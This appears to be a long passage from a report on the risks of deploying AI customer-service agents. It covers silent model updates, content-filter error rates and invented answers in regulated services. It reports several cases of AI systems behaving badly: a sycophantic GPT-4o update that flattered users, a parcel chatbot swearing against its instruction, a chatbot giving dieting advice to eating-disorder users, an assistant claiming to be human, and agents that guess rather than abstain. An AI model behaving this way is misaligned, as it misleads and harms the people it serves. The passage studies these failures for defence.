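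Correctness scores need the same request-by-request comparison, because averages hide losses in large commercial models too. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 benchmark questions. They asked each model every question 50 times, which is enough to separate real changes from noise. Upgrades that raised the average score by up to 7.3 percentage points still made the model reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions.

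### The DPD chatbot and the GPT-4o update

In January 2024 the parcel company DPD switched off the AI part of its UK customer chat. Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, had been trying to find a missing parcel and could not reach a person. He asked the chatbot for a joke and then for a poem, which described a chatbot "useless at providing help" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). The chatbot also swore when he asked it to, despite an instruction not to. One post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*.

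DPD said it had run an AI element in the chat successfully for years and that the error "occurred after a system update yesterday", but it did not say what the update had changed. Only DPD's statement links the error to the update. Beauchamp was coaxing the chatbot, so the earlier version might also have sworn if anyone had asked. If DPD was right, a routine update weakened a rule that may have been unrelated to the update's purpose, and a test of parcel tracking would not have shown this. The chat appeared to be back online by the following Monday.

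OpenAI had far more resources for testing than a parcel company, but in April 2025 it still released an update that it had to withdraw within days. The update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something impulsive. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

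OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The assumption that a change has only local effects failed inside the provider's own process.

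Before release, automated evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a trial that compares two versions on live users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm or refute this. It released the version because of the positive evaluation and A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours.

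OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A company whose service ran on a model updated this way would have had no reason to rerun its tests that week. A refund agent that is keener to please is probably also more likely to give in to a customer who pleads on day 34.

### What the remedies leave open

Deployers can protect themselves against a moving alias by pinning, which means requesting a dated snapshot and staying on it until they choose to switch. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or versioned names, and the absence of suspected changes at OpenAI's endpoints in 2025 suggests that pinning can work well. But customers have to trust the provider, because Abraham and Bucknall found none that lets an outsider verify that the model now answering is the one in the published safety tests.

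One small study suggests that a pinned model may have changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 that produced a strong effect in May 2026 and none in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the model name were identical, and concluded that only a silent update could explain the difference. That conclusion seems too confident to me given only eight runs per month, since a fault in the test setup could also produce eight results of exactly zero. The evidence that the servers around a model can fail is firmer. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on three bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

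Pinned versions are also eventually retired. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) estimates that retirements force a migration roughly every 12 months. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days. That may leave little time to migrate. At the software company Tursio, the first migration of prompts to a new model took a couple of months, though *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that a structured procedure later cut this to a couple of weeks.

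Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models, and estimated that 82% of them were made after the shutdown date. Not all of these applications had broken. Repairs made up 40% of the late migrations, and many of the rest had no mention of breakage. The sample consisted of open-source projects, and a company with paying customers would probably be more careful. However, popular projects in the sample migrated no earlier than obscure ones. Longer notice seems to help. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of migrations were late, compared with 13% after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API.

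Some of the failures were easy to miss. In one application that identified dog breeds, the code responded to the missing model error by answering "Golden Retriever" every time. A customer chat that responds to the error with a polite apology could also go unrepaired for weeks.

Pinning therefore replaces a series of small, unannounced changes with one large change on a date the provider sets. Teams are often tempted to rewrite the prompts at the same time, but then nobody can tell which change caused a new fault, so Badagi and colleagues advise testing the new model with the old prompts first. A deployer can avoid having its model retired by a provider if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but then it has to maintain the model itself, and its prompts, documents and customers will keep changing.

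A regression suite can show whether the new version still does what the old one did. Chishti and colleagues propose that the deployer write down what the agent must do, group the tests by risk, set a threshold for each group, and block the update if any group falls short. A retailer might demand a perfect score on battery safety and accept 95% on delivery questions. This would have exposed the drop in Commey's document scores. Deciding what to include and how many runs to require is difficult, and Chishti and colleagues list both as unsolved. OpenAI's suite contained no test for sycophancy because nobody had made such a test a condition of release. Badagi and colleagues recommend running the suite every day as well as after each known change, which gives the retailer a chance of noticing an update that the provider never announced.

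Staged release limits how many customers use a bad version. The retailer could send 1% of its 50,000 monthly conversations to the new agent and watch for problems. But if the update doubled the error rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, the expected number of wrong answers in those 500 conversations would rise only from one to two, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Staged release is much better at catching a severe fault, such as an agent that can no longer look up orders. What it catches also depends on what is measured. OpenAI's A/B test in effect measured whether users liked the new version, and a sycophantic model does well on that measure.

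The retailer can quickly roll back anything it controls, provided it has kept old copies of its prompt, documents and tool code. It cannot restore a model version that the provider has retired, or move the provider's alias back to an earlier version. Rolling back also does not correct wrong answers that customers have already received, so someone has to search the conversations from the affected days and decide whether to honour the refunds the agent promised.

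The strictest remedy, proposed by Narayanan and Nagaraj, is to suspend the agent as soon as its underlying model changes and restore it only after it passes a full set of tests. They allow no exceptions for agents in the two highest of their three risk tiers. They have tried the scheme only in a simulation with artificial data, and a retailer that adopted it would need enough staff to answer every customer while the tests ran. The scheme could also miss a change, because it detects new models by regularly checking the version number that the provider reports, and a silent update may leave that number unchanged.

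## Content filters and the harmful replies they miss

Tests, approvals and change control happen before the customer asks a question. A content filter runs during the live conversation, so it can stop a harmful reply that never came up in testing.

### From a reply to a decision

A typical filter works in four steps.

1. Taxonomy. The developer lists the kinds of harm to look for, such as violence, hate or self-harm. The filter in *PGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 29 categories.
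2. Score. A classifier reads the reply, often together with the conversation so far, and gives it a number between 0 and 1 for each category. Many filters are themselves language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". In that case the score is the probability of the word "unsafe".
3. Threshold. The software compares each score with a cut-off. PGuard has one for each category, and different ones for users' messages and the model's replies.
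4. Action. A reply that scores below the threshold passes. If it scores above, the software can block it and show a stock message, make the model rewrite it, or just record it for someone to read later.

Suppose the agent tells a customer to charge a swollen battery overnight, and the filter scores the reply at 0.7 for physical danger. The filter would block the reply at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

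Some developers let the deployer choose how many misses and false alarms to accept. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a filter whose balance between the two can vary with the use. Filters built on language models often come with a fixed threshold instead, according to *TWGuard* (2026).

Most chat software shows the reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that checks only the finished reply acts too late. PGuard can score the text every few words. Of the harmful replies it caught in tests, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. By then, the customer may already have read the opening.

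### One harmful reply in 10,000

Three quantities describe how well a filter does:

- Recall is the share of harmful replies that it blocks.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it blocks.
- Precision is the share of blocked replies that were harmful.

Take an agent that sends a million replies, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with 95% recall blocks 95 of them and misses 5. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless replies, or about 10,000. Its precision is

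$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked replies was harmful. Better recall hardly changes this. A filter that caught all 100 harmful replies would still have a precision of only 0.99%, because harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to 1. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would do much more, raising precision to 8.7%.

Whether such a filter is worth running depends on how bad the two errors are. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses a simple cost formula:

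$$R = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the false-positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful content that gets through, and $\lambda$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Without a filter, FA = 0 and Miss = 1. With the numbers above, the filter is better than no filter only if $\lambda$ is more than about 105, the number of harmless replies it blocks for each harmful one. Missing dangerous battery advice is easily that much worse than a false alarm, but missing a mild swear word probably isn't.

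Published tests tend to make precision look much better than this, because they contain far more harm than real traffic does. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter from the health company Verily caught 99.0% of mental health crises, with a false-positive rate of 0.8% and a precision of 99.2%. But judging by the error counts, about half of the test messages were crises. For abuse, a rarer category in the same test, precision was 88.6%, even though the false-positive rate was about the same. If 100 messages in a million were crises, the filter's overall precision would be about 1.2%.

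The same effect appears in real conversations. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company where most of them work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the classifier's ratings and found signs of suicide or self-harm risk in six. The classifier, a language model, had flagged all six and five others. Its false-positive rate was under 1%, but nearly half of its flags were wrong, even though risk was 100 times as common in these conversations as harm is in the example above. Six cases are too few to establish its recall, which could be as low as 54%.

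### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful replies and blocks more harmless ones. To see how quickly the costs grow, suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful replies form two bell curves of the same width, with their centres 3.97 standard deviations apart. If the threshold is $t$ standard deviations above the average harmless score, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = 1-\Phi(t) \qquad \text{recall} = \Phi(3.97 - t)$$

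where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its centre. The third row of the table is the filter from the example, and the other rows are the same filter with a different threshold.

| Threshold $t$ | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.72 | 60% | 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 38% |
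| 3.09 | 81% | 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 2.33 | 95% | 1% | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1.64 | 99% | 5% | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Reducing the number of missed harmful replies from 5 to 1 means blocking another 40,000 harmless ones. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because the filter's scores for harmful and harmless replies overlap.

Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, but the trade-off is the same. For *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) had psychologists label 1,134 user messages in 67 mental health conversations. Raising recall from 90% to 95% increased the false-positive rate of their best filter from 3.1% to 5.4%, and that of gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, a larger general-purpose filter, from 8.4% to 13.3%. Only about 42 of the messages were unsafe, so the higher recall meant catching about two more of them.

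A better classifier can reduce one error without increasing the other, because it more clearly separates the messages it should block from those it should allow. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for hostile and off-topic messages and reports results for 2,000 turns of conversation. Adding and refining a list of permitted requests cut misses from 249 to 47, while wrong blocks barely changed, from 37 to 36. Adding a list of forbidden requests as well cut misses to 20 but raised wrong blocks to 82.

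A threshold that works on one set of conversations can be useless on another. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a method that adds up risk over a conversation. With a threshold chosen on one dataset, the method flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample from another, but it flagged none of them with a threshold chosen on different data. A retailer that uses a filter's default threshold should therefore measure both false alarms and missed harmful replies on its own chats, though it may have to write the harmful examples itself.

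### Error rates of current filters

Hu ran four widely used open filters on the same items from six English safety tests. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose language models in the comparison, which wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses fall outside that policy. Those misses are still a problem for a deployer who assumes the filter covers everything customers would consider harmful.

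Filters do much worse on subtle replies. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote the test cases in *BabelSafe* from rules in AI laws and official guidance, covering 13 language settings. They deliberately made the harmful replies borderline, so that each breaks a rule in measured, professional language. Nine of the 11 existing filters tested caught 24% or less of these replies. A tenth, Llama Guard 3 1B, caught 45% but also flagged 45% of the acceptable replies, which is no better than chance. The best, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, caught 44% with almost no false alarms.

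These numbers probably overstate how bad the filters are. The researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the rule at issue, but most of the other filters had to use their own general categories. Human annotators agreed with the test's labels only about 82% of the time. The filter that did best overall was the researchers' own, trained on similar data, and even it caught only 49% of the harmful replies. A customer service agent's bad replies are likely to be polite and professional too, so this result is worrying.

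Long conversations create many chances for a false alarm. The conversations that Farinhas and colleagues collected had about 17 user messages each. At a false-positive rate of 5.4% per message, 61% of entirely harmless conversations of that length would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent ($1 - 0.946^{17} \approx 0.61$). False alarms probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the share. Support chats are usually shorter and less emotional than therapy sessions, which should also lower it.

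Content filters may be less accurate in African languages than in English. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight filters on short dialogues between a user and an agent, in English and ten African languages. It scored each filter by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the dialogues and rules were both in an African language, seven of the eight filters scored lower than in English. gpt-oss-safeguard 120B fell from 95 to 52, and its smaller 20B version fell from 97 to 78. The exception was PolyGuard, a multilingual filter, which rose from 58 to 61. The African versions were machine translations, and although the researchers discarded the worst of them, translation errors may explain part of the drop.

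Widely spoken languages seem to cause filters less trouble. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a common test set of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies in 17 languages, including Arabic, French and Japanese, and traces it to an English collection called WildGuardMix. *PGuard* reports results for both, which allows a rough comparison. On replies, the Qwen3Guard-Gen filter scored 78 both in English and across the 17 languages, while an older filter, WildGuard, fell from 72 to 65.

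The models behind the filters don't always do worse outside English either. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested how 61 model configurations responded to harmful requests and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The study measured the models' own refusals, not separate filters. A deployer can't assume that test results in another language will match the English ones or be worse.

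Over-blocking varies even more between filters. A customer who writes that their headphones are "killing" their ears may trip a filter that reacts to words rather than meaning. *PGuard* compares filters on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Five separate filters that can check both prompts and replies wrongly flagged between 4% and 10% of the prompts on average. Four of them flagged less than 2% of the replies, but PolyGuard flagged 11%.

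Ordinary traffic is easier for filters, though how much easier depends on the traffic. In tests by Alibaba's researchers, Qwen3Guard-Gen blocked 0.5% of harmless replies to simple instructions and 3.9% of those in real chatbot conversations. The tests used its strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe. If the retailer's agent sent 50,000 replies a month, those rates would mean roughly 230 to 2,000 wrong blocks. In *TWGuard*, developers who have run a filter say that false positives substantially degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs. A deployer in that position might naturally raise the threshold for blocking, which would let more harmful replies through.

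Filters will no doubt improve, but theoretical results suggest that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter much less powerful than the model it checks can catch every harmful reply.

### Tessa's dieting advice

All of these tests assume that a reply is either harmful or harmless. Some replies are harmful only to certain people.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, offered a chatbot called Tessa that researchers had designed to help prevent eating disorders. In spring 2023, NEDA promoted Tessa while closing its long-running human helpline. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa suggested that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders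 chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Maxwell said the advice "might sound benign to the general listener", but that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder.

NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported that the shutdown came less than a week after news of the plan to replace the helpline staff. NEDA later said that its decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate. A psychologist who tried the chatbot before it went offline got similar advice. Gizmodo noted that outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users had received such advice.

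Tessa's designers had tested a version that could give only prewritten answers. In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new answers. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said NEDA was never told about it and would not have approved it. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general and nobody told NEDA about this one. Either way, NEDA had approved a different chatbot from the one its users were talking to.

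NEDA also had warnings, including one in October 2022 from the head of another eating disorder charity, who reported that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over chips. Cass removed the wording and said it came from the prewritten script, but a leader of the original design team denied that her team had written it. If Cass was right, prewritten answers weren't safe for these users either.

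A general-purpose content filter, if Tessa had one, would probably have passed the advice, which resembles what ordinary weight-loss leaflets recommend. Lowering the threshold for blocking would not have solved the problem. A filter that checks only the reply gives it the same score for every reader, so it must either block the advice for everyone or pass it for everyone.

NEDA knew who its users were. Thompson said the advice broke NEDA's own policy, and a filter that accepts custom rules could have enforced a ban on weight-loss tips. A shop that sells fitness trackers would find the same ban harder to justify. If 1 in 100 customers who ask its agent about losing weight has an eating disorder, a ban withholds ordinary advice from 99 people to protect one. The agent usually can't tell which customer has the disorder, and few customers would want a shop to ask them about it.

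Models also seem more prone to this kind of harm than to more obvious kinds. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash and six general-purpose models with prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. All seven gave harmful answers more often about eating disorders than about suicide and self-harm. The rates were 54% and 29% for GPT-5.2, and 8.4% and 0.4% for Ash. The researchers tested the general-purpose models without the extra protections that a finished product might add.

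Some messages reveal a risk only when read with earlier parts of the conversation. One Ash user described a private code of symbols and colours for thoughts of self-harm. Later messages written only in that code did not trigger the safety classifier, though a person who remembered the explanation would have understood them.

### Olive's mother

In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported that its phone assistant, Olive, had started talking about its family. When one caller gave a date of birth while trying to reschedule a delivery, Olive replied that its mother was born the same year. Another user said that Olive had kept telling their own mother it was a real person and had talked about its mother's angry voice.

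Many people took this for generative AI running out of control. In *Woolworths "Angry Mother" AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*, Roche (2026) presented it as a lesson about missing safeguards and mentioned that Woolworths had agreed in January to rebuild Olive on Google's Gemini.

Woolworths gave a different cause. A spokesperson said a team member had written "a number of responses about birthdays" several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that the company had removed them after customer feedback. The new version of Olive had not launched yet, according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*. The company's explanation fits the first report well, because the remark came right after a date of birth. It doesn't obviously explain the angry voice or the claim to be human, but those come from a single second-hand account.

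So Olive is poor evidence about what language models do, but better evidence about the categories that content filters use. A profanity filter could have caught the swearing by DPD's chatbot, but a story about someone's mother would score near zero in all the usual categories because it isn't violent, hateful or sexual. A deployer could add a rule that the agent must never claim to have relatives, but someone would first have to see the need for it, and someone at Woolworths had deliberately written lines in which Olive made that claim.

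### What filters reduce

A filter is still worth using despite these failures. Farinhas and colleagues tested adding one to a working chatbot in 725 simulated conversations, with a language model playing patients who began with ordinary worries and then revealed a crisis. Whenever the filter flagged a message, the software instructed the chatbot to respond to the danger. With GLM-4.6, one of the three chatbot models they tried, the share of conversations in which the chatbot engaged harmfully fell from 13.7% to 3.3%, and the share in which it ignored the crisis fell from 25.1% to 7.6%.

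The researchers built that filter themselves for mental health, and another language model did the grading. The best general-purpose filter in the same test still cut harmful engagement by half. Filters can also add little delay. PGuard increases a large model's response time by between 0.8% and 2.3%.

A filter's misses don't always reach the user as harm, either. In 20,000 real conversations with Ash, clinicians confirmed 80 that involved suicide or self-harm risk and that the safety classifier had missed. In 77 of them the chatbot gave the user crisis resources anyway. (How far a deployer can rely on several controls together is a separate question.)

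What filters demonstrably reduce, then, is harm that somebody has named in advance and that shows in the text.

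## Invented answers in regulated services

Content filters are unlikely to catch an invented answer, such as a 45-day return period for a loyalty club that doesn't exist. Such an answer usually costs a shop a refund it didn't owe, but a bank, clinic or benefits office may break a rule just by giving it.

### Why models invent facts

Providers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a "base model". In post-training, providers adjust the base model to follow instructions and make fewer false statements, among other things.

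Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining leads to false statements even if every training document is true. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch, which nobody can work out from a rule, and it assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements it produces with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because calibrated models predict text better.

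The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some true facts never appear in the training data. To estimate how often such facts will come up in new text, take the share of training statements that appear exactly once. A birdwatcher can use the same trick. If 20 of her first 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.
2. A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability on statements it hasn't seen.
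3. Nothing in the training data separates the unseen truths from the unseen falsehoods, and the falsehoods are far more numerous. Nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

In symbols, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{300\,|\text{Facts}|}{|\text{Possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training statements, $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of them that appear exactly once, and Mis measures how miscalibrated the model is. The last two terms are corrections that are small if falsehoods vastly outnumber truths and the training set is large.

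Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of some kind, 20 million of which appear once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every truth. Then $\widehat{MF}$ is 0.2 and the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0007. When a perfectly calibrated base model makes statements of this kind, at least 19.9% of them will be false. If Mis is 0.05, the minimum falls to 14.9%.

The bound is useless for some simple facts. A person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the third term is $300/364 \approx 0.82$, which exceeds the 0.2. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a version with different corrections that also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". With 100 million training examples and 20% of birthdays appearing only once, it gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for a calibrated model.

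The proof relates a model's errors in writing answers to its errors in judging them. Any model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The proof shows that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this judge's error rate, minus some correction terms. A model that can't distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore also produce wrong ones.

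Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models trained on facts about films. As the share of facts appearing only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rise was smaller than the simple 1-to-1 prediction, but the models also became less calibrated, which lowers the bound. They then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples, in some cases only 5% of them, which cut hallucinations by up to 40%.

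Giving up calibration doesn't remove the problem entirely, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the assumption and look only at how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data, which they call its innovation rate. If at most $K$ of the $|U|$ unseen statements are true, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1-\frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

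Suppose 10% of a model's statements are new and one unseen statement in a million is true. Then, with at least 99% probability ($\delta$ = 1%), at least 9.999% of everything the model produces is false. More training data alone does not help while the model keeps producing new statements.

This result makes the strong assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for a stranger's birthday but wrong for "day 34 is too late for a 30-day refund", which follows from the refund rule even if the statement is new. The rule itself is arbitrary, however, since nobody can deduce that a shop allows 30 days and not 28. Company policies, fees and eligibility limits are mostly arbitrary in the same way, and many appear rarely or never in the training data.

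### The option of not answering

Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. A deployer can make any agent more like this by having it abstain more often, but more customers will then go without an answer.

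Fully trained models still guess when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

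Their remedy is to put a penalty in the instructions of every test. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t$ = 50% a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at $t$ = 90% it costs 9.

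A deployer can use the same formula in reverse. If a wrong answer about mortgage eligibility does 19 times as much damage as a right answer does good, the agent should answer only when it is at least 95% sure. But writing that threshold into the system prompt works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training and less so after it. GPT-4 is an old model, so a deployer would have to measure calibration in the one it uses.

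### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in business, health, law, software and other fields. The testing firm reports a "hallucination rate", but this is not the share of all answers that are false. It is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

or, of the questions a model failed to get right, the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none.

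Leading models differ widely on this measure. In Artificial Analysis's results from October and November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the last two at maximum effort. Settings also affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high effort in October and is now 4% at medium effort, but Artificial Analysis also revised its questions in October, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

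A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. The lowest rate after the two Gemini models is 8%, from the tiny LFM3-1.7B. In an earlier round, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. Models this small probably decline to answer most of the questions.

A model with a high hallucination rate can also give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, because those wrong answers make up that share of the 21% of questions it failed to get right.

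Whether that is better than a cautious model depends on the cost of an error. Imagine a model that gets 50% of the questions right and answers wrongly on 4% of the rest, or 2% of the total. Its net score would be 48, well below Fable's 67. The net score charges 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to $t$ = 50%. At a charge of 9 points, Fable's score falls to $79 - 9 \times 12 = -29$, while the cautious model's is $50 - 9 \times 2 = 32$. A quiz app should choose Fable, and a pension provider might prefer the cautious model. (Fable might also abstain more if its instructions mentioned the larger penalty.)

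The best models have improved a lot. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best ones scored only slightly above 0. The current version is harder because the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

That test, though, measures what a model can recall, whereas a bank's customer-service agent should answer from the bank's documents. Other measures give very different numbers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. The same edit lowered the predecessor's figure from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. A deployer who sees 2% on one page and 59% for a closely related model on another should check what each rate counts and what it divides that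 count by.

### What can go wrong with retrieval

Retrieval should prevent many invented answers, because the model no longer has to produce the rule from memory. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make things up when it answers from a given document, since software could in principle check the answer against the document and discard it if the two conflict.

The search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Software computes one for each passage in the company's documents and one for the customer's question, or for a query that the model writes. It then gives the model the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the one for the question or query.

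The best measurements of where this breaks down come from τ-Banking, a simulated support desk for a financial technology company. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) gave agents 698 documents on accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures. The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. A program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. Most of the researchers work for Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents.

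**The document is missing.** The search returns its highest-ranked passages even if none of them answers the question. These passages will look relevant, and the model may make up a plausible answer, as when the support bot for the code editor Cursor invented a limit on how many devices a subscriber could use.

Perhaps more often, the document exists but the search doesn't find it. With one search method, Claude Opus 4.5 had found 57% of the documents it needed by the end of the conversation, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning had found only 28%. An agent that needs many documents is much more likely to miss at least one. If it had an independent 95% chance of finding each document, it would find all 18.6 only about 39% of the time ($0.95^{18.6} \approx 0.39$).

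Shi and colleagues tried skipping the search and putting all the documents in the model's context. Of the models that could take that much text, the best passed about 12% of the tasks, less than half the score of the best agent that searched.

**The document is out of date.** If change control leaves an old fee schedule in the document store beside its replacement, the two may differ by only one number, and a similarity search would then rank them almost equally. Checking the answer against its source doesn't catch the error, because the answer matches the old schedule.

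Two current rules can conflict. A bank's general page might promise a decision on credit limits within two days, while its page on disputes suspends all such decisions, and the agent has to work out which one governs the case. The company may have created the conflict itself, as when Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's own web page about bereavement fares.

τ-Banking includes rules that interact in this way. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise their credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents took the two requests in the order the customer made them, without noticing that one would block the other. In another task, the customer wants the savings account with the highest interest rate. Some documents advertise a bonus rate for customers who also take a certain credit card, but a different account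 pays more without it. Many agents recommended the card. Mistakes about how products interact made up about 14.5% of the failures, according to an analysis in which language models explained what had gone wrong.

**The model misreads the right document.** Shi and colleagues also gave the agents exactly the documents they needed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still passed only 39.7% of the tasks, and its pass^4 was 26.8%. A better search engine cannot fix those failures. Some happened because agents trusted the customer over the record. In one task, the system showed that a dispute was still under review, but many agents paid the credit after the customer claimed that the bank had approved it.

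Newer models have doubled the best score within a year, but the best agent still fails about half the time. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. In a later round, Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, three models score just above 50%, led by Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%.

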